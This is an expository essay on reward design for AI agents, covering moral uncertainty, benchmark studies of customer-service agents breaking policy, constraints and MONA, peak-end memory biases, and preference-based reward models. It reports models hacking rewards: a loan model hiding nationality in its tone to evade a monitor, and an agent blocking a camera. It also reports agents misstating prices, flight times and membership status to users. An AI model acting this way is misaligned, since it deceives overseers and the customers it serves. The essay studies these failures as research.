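If an agent loses 5 points for harming someone and earns 5 for compensating them, its total is 0, the same as for doing no harm. The agent will then cause harm and compensate for it whenever it gains anything from the harm. It would be better to subtract 5 for the harm and another 5 if the agent doesn't make amends, so that doing no harm scores 0, harm with amends scores −5, and harm without amends scores −10. The state needs one extra memory value to record whether the agent still owes someone compensation.

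Many ethical views judge acts as well as results. Ecoffet and Lehman contrast utilitarian theories, which hold that we should maximise well-being, with *deontological* theories, which roughly judge an act by whether it follows certain rules. A utilitarian might lie to save a life, where a deontologist might still tell the truth. Many deontological theories also treat punching a stranger as worse than failing to stop someone else from doing it, even though the stranger suffers the same injury.

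A strict consequentialist can also support the airline's identity check because it reduces risk. The two sides disagree more clearly about an undiscovered lie that does no harm and makes no future harm more likely.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, observes that scoring the outcomes of actions naturally fits consequentialism, but a reward can also score the actions themselves. Ecoffet and Lehman score every combination of state, action and next state separately under each moral theory, so a rule against lying can lower the score of the lie itself.

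A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right could weight each theory's score by the probability that the theory is true. Suppose a lie gains 3 points on the utilitarian score and loses 10 on the rule-based one. With 80% confidence in utilitarianism, the total is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4, so the agent should lie. But nobody knows how many utilitarian points a broken rule is worth. If the rule-based penalty were 20, the total would be −1.6 and the agent should tell the truth. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore suggest giving each theory an equal budget of votes and weighting the votes by confidence, so the choice of units doesn't matter. In one version, however, raising the stakes under one theory doesn't increase that theory's influence.

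### How many successes hide a violation?

The airline example is invented, but Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for similar cases in real models in *Beyond Task Completion*. They used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent gets the company's rules and access to its database. The standard score depends mainly on whether the database ends up as it should.

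They evaluated the agents on four aspects: whether they completed the task, how efficiently they did so, how well they served the customer, and whether they followed proper procedure. They then counted a success only if it also passed six yes-or-no checks:

- *Policy compliance*: the agent's actions followed the company's rules.
- *Policy faithfulness*: the agent described those rules correctly.
- *Execution consistency*: the agent's claims about its actions matched what it did.
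- *Data faithfulness*: the agent reported prices, dates and other data correctly.
- *Intent adherence*: the agent respected the customer's stated wishes.
- *Question fulfilment*: the agent answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't.

Each check returns 1 or 0, and the new score is the original score multiplied by all of these values, so a single failed check turns a success into a failure.

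| Model | Tasks | Successes by the standard score | Successes that also pass all six checks | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

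The checks also changed the ranking of the models. Mistral beat Kimi on the shop tasks by the standard score, but did worse once violations counted. Each model attempted every task four times, and GPT-5 succeeded all four times on 58% of the shop tasks. It did so without any violations on only 24%, the best such result for any model on either set of tasks.

GPT-5 was also the judge, so it was judging its own work. The team checked a random sample of 150 of its judgements and agreed with 89.3% of them. They also reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged for a violation, and confirmed 30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral. In a few of the unconfirmed cases, the judge had mistaken a difference in wording for a false statement. The flagged violations were therefore mostly real, but this review didn't cover unflagged cases, so it doesn't show how many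 violations the judge missed.

In the reviewed cases, GPT-5 most often broke the airline's rules, Kimi most often misstated them, and Mistral most often got data wrong. All three had perfect scores for referring to the right account and protecting personal data.

In one of Kimi's successes, a customer wanted to move a trip to the next day. Kimi booked the right flights but told the customer that the second one left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. The database was correct, but the customer had the wrong departure time. A result-based reward could catch this if the final state included the customer's beliefs, which could be checked, for example, by asking the simulated customer when the flight leaves.

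A case involving Mistral is harder to catch that way. A customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, but the agent charged $209 to their gift card and mentioned that amount only afterwards. The upgrade did cost $209, so the database matched the expected one, and by the end the agent had told the customer the correct amount. Only the conversation shows that the customer hadn't agreed to that price.

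Sometimes the harm would come only after the test is over. In one run, a customer falsely told GPT-5 that she was a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but still described her as Gold when it transferred her to a human colleague. The run counted as a success because the database hadn't changed, but the colleague might then have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

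In other cases, the benchmark's expected final state was wrong. A simulated customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket that the rules didn't allow it to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered a new booking for $186. The customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 couldn't make the booking. It got full marks because the database hadn't changed, and would have got zero if it had made the booking. A better check on results would help in cases like this.

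The checks also give every violation the same weight. Telling a Gold member they get one free bag when they get three counts as much as charging someone three times the price they agreed to. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by severity in future work.

### Is every violation a wrong?

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, found an even higher rate of violations. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check a record of everything the agent did against them. They applied it to 424 records from τ²-bench, a related benchmark that adds a telecoms company. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome score.

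But many of the violations were minor. Across all 140 Claude runs, the tool counted 723 violations. In 449 of them, the agent wrote to the customer and used a tool in the same message, which its instructions didn't allow. In another 11, it did a sum itself instead of using the calculator, as when it correctly added $248 and $259. These counts include failed runs, so we can't tell from them how many of the 48 runs had a more serious violation.

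In one of the successful runs, a customer thought she had booked several flights for the same day by mistake. The agent found the overlapping bookings, asked which ones she wanted to cancel, and cancelled the two she chose. AgentPex scored the run 85 out of 100. It flagged the agent for combining text with tool calls, not looking up the bookings again afterwards, and telling the customer, "Your updated travel itinerary now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. None of this seems to have wronged the customer.

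We can separate wrongs from other broken rules by asking who could reasonably complain if they knew everything that happened. If an agent opens someone's account without checking the caller's identity, the account holder can complain, even if the caller turns out to be genuine. If an agent sends text and a tool call together, the developer may have to fix a bug, but the customer has nothing to complain about. If an agent does arithmetic without the calculator, it takes a small risk that the customer might care about if the sum were large.

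Counting violations can therefore give a misleading picture of how models treat people:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and tool call in the same message | 449 | 29 | 0 |
| Skipped a required identity check | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Score for following workflow rules, out of 100 | 59.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score for following workflow rules, but it was the only model that changed accounts without first verifying the customer's identity. A reward that subtracted one point per violation would rank it far above Claude.

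Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers should state which instructions are mandatory and which are only guidance. That would help, but an instruction can be mandatory for purely technical reasons, so designers would still have to decide which rules protect people.

### Keeping constraints separate from the reward

One remedy is to treat rules of conduct as constraints rather than as part of the reward. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025), the agent maximises its reward, but only among policies that satisfy the constraints. One example is a home-care robot that reminds an elderly person to take their medication, helps them shower and makes breakfast. It is rewarded for finishing quickly. But people expect breakfast to come after the shower on most days and medication to come after breakfast except on fasting days,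 and the person should be free to linger over their coffee. Makarova and Abbas argue that it's hard to find a reward that balances all this correctly.

A constraint also differs from a penalty in that it still holds when there is more to gain from breaking it. Suppose an assistant earns 7 points if it takes the time to get consent and 10 if it doesn't. A penalty of 5 for skipping consent reduces the 10 to 5, so the assistant asks. On a busy day, skipping consent might earn 20, or 15 after the penalty, so the assistant stops asking. Under a constraint, it has to ask however much it could gain by not asking.

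Makarova and Abbas write their constraints in a logic with terms such as "eventually" and "until", so a constraint can concern the order of events. A constraint can also include probabilities, because a robot in an unpredictable world can rarely guarantee anything. A robot required to respect someone's privacy with a probability of at least 99% may still intrude on one visit in a hundred.

Constraints work best for things an agent must not do. Dargasz imagines a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. The robot might knock people into the river, and other people may already have fallen in. She treats not pushing anyone as a constraint, which software can enforce by blocking certain actions. Rescuing someone takes a series of actions, so she treats it as a task the robot has to learn. Without the constraint, a robot rewarded for each rescue could earn more by pushing people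 in and pulling them out again.

The two duties can also conflict. If someone is standing on the bridge between the robot and a drowning person, the robot may have to push the person on the bridge to save the one in the water. Dargasz's robot learns how to rank its duties from a moral judge, such as a group of people affected by the system, who corrects it case by case. With an absolute constraint against pushing people, the robot would let the person drown.

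Microsoft has proposed constraints of this kind for its own models. Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. The code is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that a model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules.

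Training on results alone would work against that last rule. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, a model that gets around a rule and finishes the task scores 1, while a model that obeys the rule and gives up scores 0. To teach the rule, a developer would have to score the workaround below an honest failure, say at −1, which would require a way to detect workarounds.

### Approving each action in advance

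Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe another remedy, which doesn't require anyone to detect the bad behaviour. They worked at Google DeepMind on *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent earns a high reward for an undesired plan that takes several steps, none of which would be enough alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the later rewards it helps to bring about, including those from such a plan. In their method, it only gets credit for:

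immediate reward + approval

To give the approval, an overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without seeing the outcome. Later rewards don't count, as if the discount factor were 0. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer at the time.

The MONA paper compares its training method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were correct and another for code that passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests it hadn't seen. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward during training but wrote better code.

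The second experiment involved a hidden wrong. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers biased the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

The model with ordinary training never mentioned nationality, but it scored higher than it could have without using that information. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described one Welsh teacher as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. When they changed the nationality on the applications but kept the same "right" answers, its score fell sharply. The MONA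 model scored about as high as a model could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

A reward for correct decisions would have favoured the discriminating model, and checking each summary also failed to reveal the discrimination. The penalty for mentioning nationality doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and it still hid the information in its tone.

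The third experiment used a simple grid where an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. The agent earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 per step. An honest solution that takes 10 steps scores 0.90, while blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both scores 1.70 if it takes 30 steps. Agents that took enough later rewards into account learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the MONA agent did the task less reliably. Letting it look a few steps ahead could restore its performance without making it block the camera.

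The approval must not depend on the actual outcome. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval for the summary. The model soon learned again to pass on nationality through its tone. This rules out step scores derived from results, such as the advantages that Jia and colleagues use.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move that experts first took for a mistake when the Go program AlphaGo played it. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but thought it might be needed for much more capable ones.

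It also can't prevent a wrong that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that contains the expected answers. The agent still has a reason to persuade the overseer that a bad action is a good one. The overseer also has to check the right things. An overseer who asked only whether cancelling the flight would help the caller would approve of both airline agents. To tell them apart, the overseer would have to ask whether the caller had proved their identity and agreed to the voucher.

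## Are people's judgements of whole episodes reliable?

People can misjudge an episode even when they have lived through all of it. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of judgements. But a reward trained on judgements of whole paths will reproduce any mistake that most people make in the same direction, because a shared bias looks the same in the data as a shared preference.

### Choosing more pain

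In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the students kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to 15°C. The water was still painful, but for most students it hurt noticeably less.

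The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) picked the long one. The long trial included all the pain of the short one plus more, so anyone who simply wanted less pain would have picked the short one.

Relief at the end seems to explain the choice. The students reported their discomfort with a dial, on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it was about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 on average during the extra half-minute of the long trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and 6 of them chose the short trial.

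Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the *peak-end rule*, according to which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. The episode's length hardly counts, which psychologists call *duration neglect*. In an earlier study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, procedures took between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on how bad patients later said the procedure was. The doctors and nurses in the room also judged each patient's discomfort by its worst and final moments. This is relevant to learned rewards because the people who supply the data often judge episodes that happened to someone else.

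In another experiment, people read lists of a stranger's discomfort, recorded every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. They judged the list 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less bad than 2, 5, 8, although the only difference is five more minutes of discomfort. Several rules would produce that verdict:

| Rule for judging discomfort | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 | Worse episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all moments | 15 | 19 | The longer one |
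| Average of all moments | 5 | 4.75 | The shorter one |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 | The shorter one |
| Sum plus the last change | 18 | 15 | The shorter one |

The last rule comes from *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2000). Someone who uses it counts every minute of pain but also cares whether the pain is easing at the end. A person who chooses the long trial therefore didn't go by total pain alone, but may still have taken the trial's length into account.

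### Lives that end too late

People judge whole lives in a similar way. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies in which people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one with additional, mildly pleasant years. The paper calls this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it had extra years that were only moderately bad.

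Suppose a life has 30 years at level 9 and we add five years at level 6. Wherever we add them, the sum rises from 270 to 300 and the average falls from 9 to about 8.6. The peak-end score falls from 9 to 7.5 if the extra years come last and doesn't change if they come in the middle. Diener and colleagues found a weaker effect when they put the extra years in the middle, so people weren't simply averaging.

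The James Dean effect could mean that many people share Fletcher's view that endings count for more, since he accepts that extra good years can make a life worse. But people may also have rated the life's quality and ignored its length, which is often sensible. Ariely and Loewenstein give the example of a colleague who asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was. It would be misleading to say "wonderful" just because you had two weeks of slightly better than average days. Your colleague wants to know what a visit is like and will decide separately how long to stay. If ratings had to reflect duration, someone who expected to live to 90 and gave a perfect life 100 points could give a perfect day only about 0.003 points.

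*Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (Rozin and Stellar, 2009) tested whether events after a person's death change how people rate that person's life. In the study, 68 students rated short life stories from 0 to 100. In one, Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease and is praised for it until he dies at 75. The students gave this life 86.0 for goodness. They gave it only 57.9 when the story added that, after his death, people discovered the drug caused serious birth defects and had done more harm than good. They gave the life of a political activist who dies in prison 24.6, or 46.1 if his country later honoured him as a hero.

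A holist could defend these changes, since Alex's life's work turned out to be a failure. But the students also changed their ratings of how much *happiness* the lives contained. Alex's fell from 84.8 to 71.7, though he enjoyed the same forty years of praise in both versions. Rozin and Stellar suggest that the students may have let their overall verdict influence the happiness rating, or had trouble setting aside something they knew and Alex didn't. Some may also have understood happiness as more than a sum of feelings. If none did, the happiness ratings would contain a plain error, and it would be risky to assume that the goodness ratings didn't.

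The study also provides some evidence on whether people judge lives as stories, as Feldman and Bradley both suspect. A separate group rated how interesting a film or book each life would make. Alex's life scored 52.1 without the posthumous discovery and 51.5 with it, so a duller story can't explain the drop in its goodness rating. The life rated least interesting, that of a man who works hard, raises two children and goes fly-fishing, came second for goodness. People's judgements about endings may be wrong, but in this study they weren't mainly based on how entertaining the lives were.

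### Where the effect is strong and where it fades

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. People's experiences at an episode's peak and end correlated at 0.58 with their overall verdicts (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), which corresponds to about a third of the variation in those verdicts. Duration had essentially no effect. Beginnings and overall trends predicted verdicts less well than peaks and ends did.

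However, the average of all moments predicted people's judgements about as well as the worst moment and the end did. An episode with a terrible worst moment and a bad end usually has a bad average too, so most episodes can't be used to tell which rule people are using. Where the end does predict the judgement, it may do so for some reason other than coming last. In the water trial, for example, the last moments were also the only ones that brought relief.

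Average feelings seem to predict overall judgements better for long and varied experiences. In the *day reconstruction method*, people divide a day into episodes and report how they felt during each. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that used this method in three national samples. The average of people's feelings, weighted by the length of each episode, best predicted how they rated the day, and they largely ignored how the day ended. This seems reasonable, since most days end with a routine activity. The average was also the best predictor in a study of holidays lasting 2 to 16 days.

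Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, found the same with a single short experience that mixed several emotions. They showed 40 students a virtual-reality film in which the viewer is an android, welcomed by its two creators and then switched off by one of them. Average feelings predicted the students' memories of the film better than peaks and ends did. They mention a holiday study in which peaks and ends predicted people's verdicts a day and three weeks afterwards, but not after seven weeks. A reward learned from the same people could therefore depend on when the designer asked them.

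Mah and Bernstein (2019) found little sign of the peak-end rule in their experiments with small gifts. More recent tests have found more support for it. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed more than 131,000 reports from 1,889 people about their everyday well-being. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced how people later rated the whole period, though this influence depended on whether the question was general or specific.

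Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, tested 32 students on a vocabulary app. How pleasant the students found the session correlated more strongly with the average of its peak and end (0.76) than with the average of all pages (0.31). Learning eight words instead of four made no significant difference to the ratings, but both sessions took only a few minutes, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of duration.

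Li and colleagues' survey shows how hard it is to separate the parts of an ordinary experience. Among 324 outpatients at a Chinese clinic, trust in the doctor correlated almost equally with ratings of the end of the visit (0.86), the visit in progress (0.84) and its high points (0.83). The patients gave all these ratings in one sitting, and someone who liked the doctor probably gave high marks throughout.

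The rule therefore works best for short, intense episodes with one dominant feeling. A ten-minute complaint to an airline that ends with a warm apology probably fits that description better than a week's holiday.

### Telling a value from an error

A preference about endings could be a value that a reward ought to respect or a side effect of how people remember, and we often can't tell which from the verdict alone. The peak-end rule averages the best moment and the last, so life A (2, 4, 6, 8) scores 8 and life B (8, 6, 4, 2) scores 5. A rater who used the rule would side with the holists without having any view about whether improvement matters. The same rater would also score life A the same as life C (8, 8, 8, 8), which is plainly better, so including some pairs like A and C would help a designer detect use of the rule.

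We can also test whether people keep the preference when they can see the full record, when they choose in advance, and when someone points out how long each episode lasts.

In a version of the first test, Liersch and McKenzie (2009, *Duration neglect by numbers*) gave 113 students records of other people's discomfort, so the students had nothing to remember. Some saw lists of numbers, and others saw bar charts with room for ten bars, one for each five-minute interval. Students who saw lists largely neglected duration, but those who saw charts rated longer episodes as worse.

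They also worked out which rule fitted each student best. With lists, 59% of the students were closest to averaging all the moments and only 19% to the peak-end rule. Group averages had made the peak-end rule look far more common than it was. With charts, adding was the most common best fit, at 37% of students.

A second experiment makes these results harder to interpret. When each chart stopped at the end of the episode, without empty space after the last bar, students partly neglected duration again. They had apparently been judging how much of the chart the bars filled. So people who see the full record may still not judge it carefully, and the designer's choice of chart partly determines their answer.

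For the second test, Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone who had just spent 60 seconds in the cold water would choose the extra half-minute over a dry towel, but they didn't try this. Ariely and Loewenstein cite an experiment in which the price people named for enduring cold-water pain in the future rose steadily with its duration. In their own experiments with annoying sounds, people gave duration more weight when they made decisions or comparisons than when they rated each sound separately.

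Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which should help. But comparing isn't a complete safeguard, because the students in the water experiment also chose between two episodes.

The third test is about attention. Most of those students could say correctly which trial had lasted longer, but their answers correlated only weakly with their choices (0.16). After comparing the durations, one of them muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Ariely and Loewenstein also describe a study in which people rated annoying sounds. People gave more weight to length in their overall ratings if they had to judge the length of each sound too.

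These results suggest that the preference for the long trial is mostly an error. Nobody gave a reason for it, and it seems likely to disappear once people think about what they are choosing. Kahneman and colleagues considered whether the students had accepted extra pain in exchange for a better memory, which would have been some reason to choose the long trial, but concluded that they had just trusted their memories.

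The preference for the uphill life does better on all three tests. Velleman's readers have the full record in view and know that the totals are equal. Pointing out the duration gives them no reason to change their preference, because both lives are equally long. Unlike the students who chose the long trial, readers who prefer the uphill life don't accept anything extra that is bad.

People also prefer experiences that improve over time when they choose in advance. According to Ariely and Loewenstein, most people would rather have four dental treatments with pain levels of 5, 4, 3 and 2 than the same treatments in reverse order. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who leaves the worst treatment until last may dread it until then. Hersch and Weltman would say that such choices show only that people like to have good things ahead of them. A fair test would have to remove the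 dread. Fletcher does this by imagining a choice that you immediately forget, but he only guesses how most people would choose.

The uphill preference passes the tests, which makes faulty memory a poor explanation for it. The preference could still be wrong, because people may be imagining more good in the uphill life than the numbers represent, as atomists suspect.

The James Dean effect is harder to classify. The people who showed it were rating lives they had read about, so they hadn't forgotten anything, but they still neglected the difference in duration. The most useful test would be to ask people in advance. Most people in the middle of a wonderful life would surely choose five more mildly pleasant years over dying tonight. If so, the effect is more like the water trial than the uphill life, and a reward learned from such ratings would be wrong to favour early death.

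### What would an optimiser of memories do?

Suppose a system that plans medical procedures is rewarded for low remembered discomfort, which follows the peak-end rule exactly. A procedure with discomfort levels of 8, 7, 7, 7 and 1 gets the same score as one with levels of 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, because the peak and final levels average 4.5 in each. Yet total discomfort is 30 in the first and only 12 in the second. The system would also be rewarded for adding a few mildly painful minutes to any procedure that would otherwise end at its worst.

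*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) discusses a trial that randomly assigned colonoscopy patients to a standard procedure or a slightly longer one. In the longer version, the doctor left the tip of the instrument still for a short time before removing it. Patients who had this version found the final moments less painful, remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant, and were significantly more likely to come back for another colonoscopy. Liersch and McKenzie note that most of the patients in the colonoscopy studies were under the influence of anaesthesia, which is one objection to drawing general conclusions from them.

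Similar methods work on pleasant experiences. In a second experiment with 56 students, Xie and Li added warm colours and friendly cartoon graphics to the vocabulary app's completion page, its final check-in page or both. Decorating either page made students remember the session as more pleasant, but only those who saw both decorated pages recalled significantly more words than those who saw the plain version. An app that maximised remembered enjoyment could learn to improve its last two screens without improving the lesson.

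There is a serious defence of adding a couple of minutes to a colonoscopy to make it seem more bearable afterwards. Colonoscopies can find cancer early, so a patient who returns because the last one seemed bearable may live longer. Armitage adds that early treatment usually costs less, which leaves more money for other patients, and that the groups who currently avoid such procedures most might benefit most. The extra minutes would cost a clinic very little.

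This defence justifies giving the patient a better memory only as a means to better health. It wouldn't justify prolonging a painful procedure that the patient will never need again, but an optimiser of remembered experience would prolong that one too.

Armitage's main objection is about consent. Patients would probably want to know that a doctor was going to prolong their discomfort for no immediate medical benefit. But telling them might weaken the effect, and the trial didn't test this because the patients didn't know which version they were getting. Patients who aren't told can't refuse, so Armitage denies that the practice is a *nudge*, a way of influencing people that leaves them free to choose otherwise.

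He also considers the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an act with a harmful side effect, provided that the harm isn't the means to the good result. Here the harm is the means, since the extra discomfort improves the memory. The doctrine also requires that no harmless act could achieve the same good, and clinics have other ways to encourage people to return.

Patients' preferences don't settle the matter, because they depend on when we ask. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain just to improve a memory. But patients who had experienced both versions would generally choose the longer one, and we usually trust people more when they know the options from experience. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference should count. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical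 dilemma for doctors.

Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, shares the intuition that a surgeon shouldn't prolong the pain, but notices that we react differently to pleasure. If someone prefers a concert to end after the best piece, we accept that they will miss some pleasant music. Broome explains the difference by saying that pain is bad in itself, wherever it comes in a life and whoever has it, while enjoyment is good because of how the person values it. On this view, a designer could defer to people's judgements of concerts but should count every minute of pain. But Broome doubts that the asymmetry can be made coherent.

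Doctors can often do better by making the worst moment less painful. Armitage points to evidence that this may also improve patients' memories more than changing the end does. Suppose a procedure has discomfort levels of 2, 5 and 8. Pain relief could lower the 8 to 6, or the doctor could add a final stage at level 4. Both changes reduce the peak-end score (the average of the worst and final levels) from 8 to 6, but pain relief lowers the total discomfort from 15 to 13, while the extra stage raises it to 19. A system trained on patients' memories would rate the two equally, and if the drug cost slightly more than the extra minutes, it would choose the extra stage.

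## What do reward models learn from comparisons of whole paths?

A reward model can learn a preference about the order of events, sound or mistaken, only if it can represent one, and the usual kind can't. People watch two whole paths, or clips from them, and choose the better one. The model is then trained to score single moments so that the sums of those scores explain the choices, and it doesn't learn any preference that such sums can't explain.

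Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this method in 2017, and most later work has kept its central assumption that only the sum of the rewards within each clip affects which one a person is likely to choose. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the clip's *partial return*. The standard model uses the same formula as before, a *logistic* function, to turn the difference between two partial returns into the probability that a person chooses one clip over the other.

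### Where the preference for the uphill life goes

Suppose 100 people compare two lives, each with four stages. Well-being goes 2, 4, 6, 8 in life A and 8, 6, 4, 2 in life B, and 80 people prefer A. A reward model that scores each stage only by its level of well-being, then adds up the scores, gives both lives the same total because they contain the same four levels. It therefore predicts a 50–50 split. More data doesn't help, because changing the score for any level changes both totals by the same amount.

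Training minimises a *loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. For these comparisons the loss stays at 0.69, its value when the model gives each option a 50% chance. A model that predicted the 80–20 split would reduce it to 0.50. A developer who saw only the loss might conclude that the raters were careless.

The result can be worse if the state includes something irrelevant. Suppose it also records whether the person has a garden, and that by chance the improving life in the data has a garden at three stages and the declining life at one. Predicting the 80–20 split requires a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39, between the two sums. The model can produce that gap by assigning 0.69 points to each stage with a garden. This makes the loss as low as possible, so the developer has no reason to suspect a problem. But a system trained on this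 model would plant gardens, and the model would predict that 94% of people prefer a declining life with a garden throughout to an improving life without one.

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) use the comparisons to estimate a score for each whole episode, then divide that score equally among the episode's moments because nobody knows in advance which moments earned it. If life A gets +4 and life B gets −4, each of A's four stages receives +1 and each of B's receives −1. Every level of well-being occurs once in each life, so every level averages 0 and the preference for A disappears.

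A reward that also depended on the next state could favor improvement over decline by adding points for going from 2 to 4 and subtracting them for going from 8 to 6. It still couldn't tell Velleman's two marriages apart if a year spent alone separated the hard years from the happy ones.

### Judging how well someone acted

Knox and colleagues think the standard model also gets people's choices wrong in much simpler cases. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five squares away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people would be indifferent between them, but hardly anyone would be.

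Their alternative scores a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When chance plays no part:

regret = best total available at the start − (rewards collected + best total available at the end)

The best possible total from five squares away is −5. The robot that moves closer collects −2 and can then get −3 at best, so its regret is −5 − (−5) = 0. The robot that moves away collects −2 and can then get −7 at best, so its regret is −5 − (−9) = 4. With regret in place of partial return, the logistic formula predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

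When outcomes depend on chance, the regret of an action is the gap between its expected total reward and that of the best action. Suppose a $1 lottery ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $100. Buying it has a regret of 90 cents whether or not it wins, while the partial return of a winning ticket is $99. Similarly, if the airline agent's skipping of the identity check costs $2 per call on average, and the check takes 50 cents' worth of time, skipping it has a regret of $1.50 even when the caller is genuine. So a comparison based on regret can count against a reckless act that happened to end well, provided that the reward includes the losses when such acts end badly.

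The regret model can also favour life A over life B, but because B falls short of what was possible, not because A improves. Suppose well-being can rise by at most 2 points per stage and never above 8. Someone who starts at 2 can't do better than life A, so its regret is 0. Someone who starts at 8 could have stayed there for a total of 32, so life B, with a total of 20, has a regret of 12. If an illness made the decline unavoidable, B's regret would also be 0 and the lives would tie.

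When chance plays no part, both models rank any two finished paths with the same starting point the same way. A life that goes 4, 2, 6, 8 and one that goes 4, 8, 6, 2 have equal totals, so they have equal regret. If the reward is momentary well-being, the two marriages tie for the same reason. Switching to regret therefore doesn't help someone who thinks that order or redemption matters in itself.

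### What the delivery game showed

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants then compared pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

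The loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. On a typical comparison, the partial return model gave the choice people made a probability of about 54%, and the regret model gave it about 57%, so regret was the better model but still a rough one. With fewer than about 100 preferences, rewards learned with the regret model more often led to near-perfect driving, but with several hundred or more, rewards learned with either model always did.

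The participants had learned the dollar rewards beforehand, so the study shows how people apply a scoring rule they know. It can't show whether they also care about the order of events for its own sake.

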